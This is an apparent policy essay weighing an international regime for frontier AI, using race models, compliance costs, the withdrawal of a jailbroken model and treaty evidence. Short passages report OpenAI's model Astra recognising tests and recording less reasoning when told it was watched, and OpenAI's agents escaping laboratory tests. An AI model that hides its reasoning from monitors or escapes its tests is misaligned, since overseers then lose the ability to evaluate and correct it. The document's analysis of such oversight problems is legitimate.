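Anthropic has not published the number of Fable users, so this estimate replaces users times value with total spending on the model times the value users got from each dollar. If Anthropic's annualised revenue in June was $55 billion, between the May and July figures, its customers spent about $2.7 billion on all its models over 18 days. Hammond reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that Fable accounted for about 11% of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools in August. The middle column uses that share, and the table's other inputs are assumptions.

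| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's share of spending | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Spending on Fable over 18 days | $136 million | $298 million | $542 million |
| Value to users per dollar spent | $1 | $2 | $5 |
| Share of value that substitutes did not recover | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss to users | $7 million | $119 million | $1.36 billion |

The result varies by a factor of 200, mostly because nobody knows how well the substitutes worked. Hua's findings support the low end for programming. Switching also took engineering work, which would add $24 million if each of the 6,000 customers who spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic needed 40 hours at $100 an hour. But users also saved money, because Opus cost half as much per token as Fable. The calculation omits any attack that Mythos 5 would have helped someone prevent, and any that the order prevented.

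### Would an international body have helped?

An international body probably could not have forbidden the order, because Lutnick justified it on national security grounds. Governments usually reserve decisions about national security for themselves, as the Council of Europe's AI convention and most trade agreements allow.

A shared technical standard might have made the order seem unnecessary. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration attack that the jailbreak had produced. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order kept very little from foreign spies. The company complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An international team with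 such a scale could perhaps have compared the models in a few days.

So could the Commerce Department's own AI safety institute. Yet the order did not go through an interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had evaluated rival models against the same standard and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A better domestic procedure might have prevented the withdrawal without a treaty. Politics may also have mattered. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and some observers saw the order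 as further punishment.

Suppose an international finding would have ended the 18-day suspension after five days if Washington had accepted it, and that the chance of acceptance was one in four. The expected saving is then a quarter of 13/18 of $119 million, or about $22 million, which is 18% of the middle estimate. The one-in-four chance is only a guess.

An international regulator with real power might also have ordered the withdrawal. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process, and a cautious regulator could have suspended Fable 5 until it had studied the Amazon report. Users would have had clearer reasons and perhaps some notice, but lifting a joint order could take longer than the two and a half weeks that one commerce secretary needed.

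### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Countries that share a law can still enforce it separately, as Italy did in 2023. On 31 March, the Italian data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April, after making changes. The GDPR applied throughout the EU, and a European board existed to coordinate the national authorities. But OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so each authority could proceed by itself. The board set up a ChatGPT task force only two weeks into the ban.

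In a first paper in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the ban's effect by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after the announcement. Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, software that can hide a user's location. People probably lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then carried on working.

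Their second paper, in 2024, used daily data on more than 36,000 users and measured the quality as well as the quantity of their work. This time they found that less experienced Italian developers produced more and better work for a short period after the ban, while experienced developers became less productive on routine tasks. According to Hua's summary, the experienced group's overall output did not change. A team led by Samira Bonabi studied the same ban, using France and Portugal as comparisons, and concluded in 2025 that access to ChatGPT raised developers' productivity by about 6%.

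The results differ this much partly because many Italians could get round the block. The studies therefore measured the effect of making ChatGPT inconvenient, and removing it completely may have had a larger effect. Public code is also a small part of the work people did with the chatbot. The first paper still suggests a correction to the formula above. If most of the loss comes in the first days, while people look for substitutes, then multiplying a constant daily value by 18 overstates the loss from a long interruption, and a body that shortened the interruption from 18 days to five would prevent less than 13/18 of the loss.

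### The extra cost of different rules

The best-known estimates of compliance costs cover a single law, the EU's AI Act, so they do not measure the added cost of complying with several different sets of rules. They also do not concern frontier models. For the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the act, a team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS added up the staff time needed for each duty and found that compliance could raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to about 17%. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, used that study to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to companies that had none of the required procedures in place, and that only 5–15% of systems would count as high-risk. The Commission, which paid for the CEPS study,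 had an interest in a low number.

Estimates of divergence come mostly from other fields.

| Estimate | How its makers obtained it | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent financial rules cost banks and other firms over $780 billion a year (2018) | Survey of about 250 compliance leaders, scaled up to the whole industry | Business at OECD and the International Federation of Accountants, which represent companies and accountants |
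| Fifty different US state privacy laws would add $98–112 billion a year in costs from out-of-state laws (2022) | Extrapolation from the expected cost of California's law | The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wants one federal law and has technology companies among its funders |
| Services exports rise by about 2.5% when two countries' rules become slightly more alike, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (2016) | Statistical comparison of trade between pairs of countries | The OECD, which promotes regulatory cooperation |

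None of these estimates can be applied to frontier AI with much confidence. The first relies on the memory of people who would like fewer rules. The second assumes that every state would pass its own law and that companies could reuse little of their work. The OECD's estimate is the most careful, but countries with similar rules also tend to share languages, legal traditions and close political relations, and a statistical model may not fully control for those factors.

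A better estimate would start from the tasks that compliance requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 2,000 staff hours to meet one country's testing rule, and 500 more for each of four smaller markets to repeat or reformat the same tests. Divergence then accounts for half of the 4,000 total hours. At $150 an hour, it costs $300,000 per model. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a start-up might skip the four smaller markets. If all five countries instead adopted a common rule that took 5,000 hours to meet, divergence would disappear, but the developer's bill would rise by a quarter. The countries could also keep their own rules and accept one another's test results, which would save most of the 2,000 extra hours and preserve some of the variety that regulators learn from.

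Rules for frontier models still differed little in 2026, because few governments had binding ones. New York's legislators rewrote much of their frontier AI law to follow California's, though the two laws' reporting deadlines still differ. A developer can satisfy a large part of both laws and of the EU's code of practice with one well-written safety framework. The cost of these differences could grow if twenty more countries passed laws without looking at the existing ones.

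### Late releases in Europe

Companies have often launched AI products in the EU months after launching them in the United States. The timing of the best-known cases is inconsistent with critics' claim that the AI Act causes these delays.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Did Britain wait too? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | No | Privacy: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
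| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | No | Not publicly explained |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Yes, until October 2024 | Privacy: a dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | No | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Yes | Not clearly explained |

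The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all of these launches. Companies might have delayed the launches in anticipation of the duties, but Meta AI and Sora also came late to Britain, which has no such act. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, less than a week after the duties began.

Apple delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October 2024. The same privacy law applied to both devices, and the same AI Act would apply to both, so of the three laws, only the competition law, or Apple's response to it, would explain the difference.

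Privacy law explains Meta's delay fairly well but Bard's only in part. Britain's privacy law was nearly identical to the EU's in 2023, yet Google launched Bard there in March. The difference must come from how regulators applied the law or how Google judged the risk. Business choices probably matter in every case, since a company with limited computing power or staff will serve its easiest markets first. These are also prominent cases rather than a random sample, so a fair estimate of the average delay would have to include the many models that reached Europe on the day of their release.

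An international regime for frontier AI would leave European privacy and competition law in place, so it could have done almost nothing to reduce these delays, however much they harmed European users.

### Do developers move to escape rules?

The clearest example of regulatory arbitrage by an AI developer is Uber's move of self-driving test cars from California to Arizona. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to get a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there, though nobody can show that California's permit system would have prevented the crash.

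Evidence for frontier models is more limited. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on American chips. They went there to get around US chip controls, not because of Malaysia's AI safety rules. Sam Altman suggested in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. In 2024, OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest models. California passed a lighter law in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there.

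One reason developers stay is that some rules, like the EU's AI Act, apply wherever a company is based, so moving gains it little. Location matters more for rules about the training itself. Getty Images, which sued Stability AI in London for copying its photographs, dropped its main claim about training in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Training abroad can therefore put a developer beyond a country's copyright law, though the case does not show that Stability chose the location for that reason. A strict rule on tests inside the laboratory, like those in which OpenAI's agents escaped, would similarly tempt developers to move the tests abroad unless several countries adopted the rule or made compliance a condition of selling there.

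Users can move much faster than developers. By the last week of June, less than two weeks after its release, GLM-5.2 had 6.7% of the traffic on OpenRouter. Its low price and good reviews would have attracted many of those users even without the US order that switched off Fable 5 worldwide. But its weights are free to download, so no government can switch it off in the same way. If future national restrictions push more people towards such models, fewer people could be using models whose safeguards can still be repaired.

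## Competition between developers and the effort put into safety

A developer can gain speed by testing less as well as by moving abroad, and it may feel it has to test less if it expects its rivals to. Many supporters of an international regime argue that without binding rules, developers put less effort into safety than all of them would choose if each could be sure that the others would do the same. A regime would correct this shortfall only if competition does reduce safety effort and if national law, liability and reputation cannot restore it.

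### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

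The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind which team succeeds, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.7, both know this, and enmity is 0.5, meaning that each team values a safe win by its rival at half the value of its own. If both take full precautions (a safety level of 1), A wins without a disaster, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.5. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would give it almost 0.7, so A has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. A stops at 0.6, because B would then have to go below 0.3 to overtake it, which is no better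 for B than letting A win. The chance of disaster is now 40%, A expects 0.6, and B expects 0.3. A wins in both cases, but both teams would have done better with full precautions. Neither team can secure that outcome alone, which is the argument for a binding rule.

Greater enmity between the teams makes the race more dangerous and an agreement harder to reach. At full enmity (e = 1), team A ends up at a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Team B gains nothing from A's success, so it has no reason to sign a rule that makes A's success more likely. A government that thinks it is losing a bitter race may be in B's position. But if neither team knows who is ahead, both can gain from an agreement even at full enmity.

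Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, n being the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

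s = µ / (e × n)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so any higher result counts as 1. With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. The table compares this with what happens when teams know more. Each later row changes one feature of the first.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
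| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| µ of 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A higher µ lowers the risk because capability then decides who wins the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. More teams usually raise the risk, but not always. With a µ of 10, full enmity and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. It is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

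Information about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. A regime that made developers disclose the capabilities of their unreleased models, without also requiring precautions, could therefore do harm. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies.

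### Which assumptions matter

The model assumes that only the winner matters, that precautions always slow developers down, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes the assumption about disasters: developers who skip precautions still move faster, but they bear the risk of a setback themselves. Private interest and the common good then conflict only for certain combinations of risk and race length, so a rule that covered every case would sometimes be useless or harmful. This version is a better fit for a faulty chatbot that gets its developer sued than for an AI that causes a worldwide catastrophe, which fits the original model.

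Even an enormous potential catastrophe may not deter anyone from racing if everyone would suffer it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the disaster would be. A player that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the disaster whether or not it waits, so by waiting it would only give up the prize.

Other researchers deny that racing is rational. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing increases several dangers and makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If these arguments are right, governments could avoid part of the loss by understanding their own interests better, and less of it would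 require a regime to prevent than Armstrong's model implies.

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues showed in 2022 that better safety techniques may not reduce the risk from a race between developers. In their models, developers trade safety against performance, and a discovery that makes AI safer can lead them to increase performance so much that total risk stays the same or rises.

A small change to Armstrong's model produces the same effect. Suppose a discovery halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution. If the two teams that each chose a safety level of 0.75 stayed at that level, the risk would fall from 25% to 12.5%. But further precautions now reduce the risk by only half as much as before, and they slow a team down just as much. Winning is also worth more, because the AI is more likely to work. Both teams therefore abandon precautions altogether, and the risk rises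 to 50%.

If the discovery instead halves how much precautions slow the teams, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. The result therefore depends on whether a discovery replaces precautions that slow development or reduces how much they slow it. If it replaces them, a binding minimum of 0.75 would preserve the whole benefit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote, similarly finds that when developers are alike, a higher price for computing power increases safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety.

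### Testing time, safety reports and promises

A study of biologists supports the idea that competition can lower the quality of work. *Race to the Bottom*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examined scientists racing to be first to publish a protein's structure. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower measured quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused it.

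Repeating that study for frontier AI would require data on how long many models were tested and how close each developer's rivals were. There are few developers, and they rarely publish how long they tested a model. Most of the evidence about them comes from single episodes and from people with a stake in the matter.

The best-known figures on testing time come from personal accounts. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its model o3, while a person who had tested GPT-4 in 2023 said they had six months. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both explanations could be true, and a comparison of two models cannot show how much each contributed.

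Having time to test a model also helps little if the tests no longer work, as OpenAI's model Astra illustrated in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, blames pressure from rivals' releases. OpenAI might have released Astra even without rivals, if only because it wanted the revenue.

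Developers' safety reporting has not declined consistently. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages long, twice the length of OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its safety report until August.

Companies have also missed or weakened several promises.

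| Promise | What happened | Did the company cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI and others, Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August | No |
| Google, 2023 and 2024: report on the safety of significant new models | The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the model's public release | No, it called the release experimental |
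| OpenAI, 2023: apply set safeguards to high-risk models | In April 2025 it reserved the right to relax them if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if its safeguards fall behind | It dropped the promise in February 2026 | Yes |

The last two cases are better evidence for the race model than the first two, which may reflect disorganisation or indifference. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and would first check that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while its competitors pushed ahead. Both companies had a motive to blame competitors for decisions that suited their own commercial interests.

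Competition cannot explain all the differences between companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven developers on safety, from C+ for Anthropic to F for China's Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The grades reflect the institute's own priorities, but companies facing much the same competition do seem to make quite different choices. Management and national law may help explain why.

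### What staff and executives say

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter had over 1,000 signatures by early August. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) later put the count at more than 1,300, with signatories from every American frontier company, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported the letter.

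In the letter, many insiders say they want outside help, but the number of signatures does not measure how much safety work their employers had cut. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, similarly told a reporter that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest account by a company head in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make serious harms more acute (quoted in Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each company would give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Then companies in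 democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with other countries, including China. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Das (2026) reported in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run or chair Anthropic's main American rivals, all supported him. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. The two governments that would have to agree did not offer similar support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to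 preserve American dominance.

Anthropic's own conduct during these months was mixed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's Ajeya Cotra judged, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Much of the speed probably came from using AI to do research, which competition rewards but a company without rivals would also want.

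### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a second essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to his explanation, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

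The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the delay into its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. In the model, AI helps people do AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further. Progress also depends on the number of human researchers and the computing power available for experiments.

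The figure is so low mainly because the delay does not stop research. During the wait, Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods with the help of its existing models. They can use those methods when training starts in January, so the new model may be better than one that began training in November. Anthropic mostly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers for six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, a 42-day wait would set research back by about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay, but the group estimates much larger effects for other restrictions.

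| Restriction | Median or estimated delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid AI self-improvement |

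Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table's second and third rows assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, and the last row is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months. They explain that the delay is no longer than this because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

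This evidence doesn't measure what a joint delay would achieve. Suppose one developer would reach a dangerous capability on 1 July and its closest rival on 15 July. A 42-day delay by the first developer alone would postpone the capability by only 14 days, because the rival would then arrive first, while a 42-day delay by both would postpone it by the full 42. A company that paused alone would mostly change who is in front. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic had made this argument.

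The difference between two or three days and 42 days is only partly due to how many developers take part, so the two figures should not be read as the benefits of acting alone and of an agreement. If every developer postponed one training run but carried on with its research, each might still lose only a few days. To gain months, a regime would have to restrict research or the use of new models in research, and those restrictions are harder to verify than the start date of a training run.

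Days of delay are also a poor measure of safety. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it lowered the probability of a disaster even if dangerous capabilities still arrive on the same date, though nobody has estimated by how much.

### Restraint without a regime

Anthropic delayed its training run although no international rule required it to, and this was not the first such delay. In February 2025, its staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg, Amodei delayed the release for almost a week to run tests, although rivals were about to launch models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. The tests suggested that the model was less capable than feared. Amodei later said that Anthropic had also held back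 its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Outsiders cannot easily check these sacrifices. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one training run and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. The best evidence that the delay was real is that Anthropic had mentioned it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That supports the race model's assumption that precautions slow developers down, although companies routinely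 list every risk they can think of in prospectuses.

Developers that show restraint can benefit from a better reputation. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this may have had little to do with safety, because an important stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes a slower effect through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with such a race to the top. But Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have not received full employee-like access at either company, partly because the companies want to protect their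 intellectual property.

Liability also gives developers a reason to take care, whatever their rivals do, if courts can make them pay for harm caused by their carelessness. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone. Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because their cost could far exceed what any company could pay.

Executives who ask for binding rules may also be protecting their lead. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but a well-meant rule can still be convenient for an established company. Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom but doubts that Amodei's moral concerns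 and self-interest can ever align. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares. Karpf concludes that rules need government penalties behind them, which the White House accord lacks.

American law could impose such penalties without a treaty, and some analysts think that would be enough to slow the race. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If these estimates are right, much of the shortfall in safety comes from the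 lack of an American law.

Lifland disagrees because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei seems to believe that a shorter domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. If a year is enough, the United States could probably slow down alone, but if ten are needed, China would have to take part. In that case, the lack of an international regime would be harmful even if the United States passed a strict law.

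## Choosing historical comparisons and reading the record of treaties

Nobody can yet observe how a US-China agreement would affect AI development, so people who argue about it turn to older regimes. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, put the number of international treaties at over 250,000, so people can find a precedent for almost any conclusion.

### Fixing the criteria before looking at outcomes

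Suppose governments set up regimes for 30 dangerous activities but not for another 30, and harm stays low in half of each group. The regimes have made no difference. But a researcher who studies only the famous successes will see 15 activities with a regime and low harm, and conclude that regimes work.

A fair list of historical comparisons has to include failures, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned biological weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The list should also include areas where no regime was agreed. UN members tried from 2001 to 2005 to agree on a treaty against cloning human beings and settled for a non-binding declaration, but there has been no confirmed case of a cloned person since. National bans, technical obstacles and a lack of demand seem to have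 been enough to prevent it. No treaty limits the use of antibiotics either, and resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The lack of a regime may have done almost no harm in the cloning case and a great deal in the antibiotics case, though nobody has shown how many of those deaths a treaty would have prevented.

Medical researchers guard against picking convenient evidence by publishing their rules for selecting studies before they have results. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) did the same for treaties in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. They planned to include only studies that evaluated impact quantitatively, concerned current or former countries, discussed an international law and measured that law's effects. At least two people would judge each study independently. Two members of the team had already summarised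 90 such evaluations and reported mixed effects, so they had some idea of what they would find. Someone choosing precedents for frontier AI knows far more about how the cases turned out. It would help to write down the criteria first and then ask a person with no stake in the argument to pick the cases.

The criteria should also specify which function is being compared, because an institution may do one job well and another badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspects nuclear sites, writes safety standards and promotes nuclear power. The natural precedents for a duty to report AI incidents are other reporting duties, such as those for air accidents and disease outbreaks. A cap on computing power for training is more like a limit on uranium enrichment or navy size, and a compulsory safety test is more like aircraft certification.

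### The largest review of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues published their results in 2022, six years after their protocol, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. Only 82 of these reported results in enough detail to combine, and they supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

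The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team needed a common scale. Its protocol had proposed dividing each effect by the normal spread of the outcome, which shows how large the effect is. The finished review instead converted each estimate to a Z-statistic by dividing it by its own standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce a Z-statistic above about 2 or below about −2. The team then pooled these figures for each policy area and used meta-regression, which relates differences between results to differences between the treaties, to look for design features associated with success.

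Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, although neither was its main purpose.

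Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Enforcement here means a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Smaller negotiations also seemed to produce more effective treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier suggests that groups of fewer than about five countries got the best results. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signature. They were much smaller when measured from ratification, and there were none when measured from entry into force, according to Hoffman's own summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

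At face value, the review is discouraging for the AI proposals of 2026, because the speakers at the UN Security Council mostly wanted incident reports and the Paris Call has no sanctions. But it is better evidence against a treaty that relies on governments' progress reports than against a duty to warn. Transparency in a treaty usually means that governments report on their own compliance. If a developer tells a hospital that an AI agent has broken into its records, the hospital can act on the warning whether or not it makes anyone more compliant.

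### Doubts about the review

Z-statistics reflect both the size of an effect and the quality of the data. Suppose a trade treaty and a security treaty each improve their intended outcome by 10%. If the standard error is 2 percentage points for the trade treaty and 10 for the security treaty, their Z-statistics are 5 and 1. Only the trade treaty looks like a success, although both worked equally well. Economists have decades of trade records for thousands of pairs of countries, whereas wars and nuclear programmes are rare. This difference in data could explain part of the gap between trade treaties and other treaties.

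The exception for finance may also be too broad. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies of agreements that protect foreign investors and found that the effect on investment was practically zero. Modelling an AI treaty on an economic one would not by itself make it effective.

States also choose which treaties to sign, as the signatories of the Helsinki Protocol did. Hoffman and colleagues rated only two of the 82 studies at serious risk of bias, which seems generous given how hard it is to correct for this self-selection. Self-selection may also explain the results on timing. Hoffman and colleagues think that negotiations change behaviour by creating shared expectations, but governments may sign when they have already begun to change. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* gives a third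 account, in which ratified treaties work slowly by giving domestic campaigners a political opening. That account is hard to reconcile with the review's weak results for ratification, unless the benefits took longer to appear than most studies lasted.

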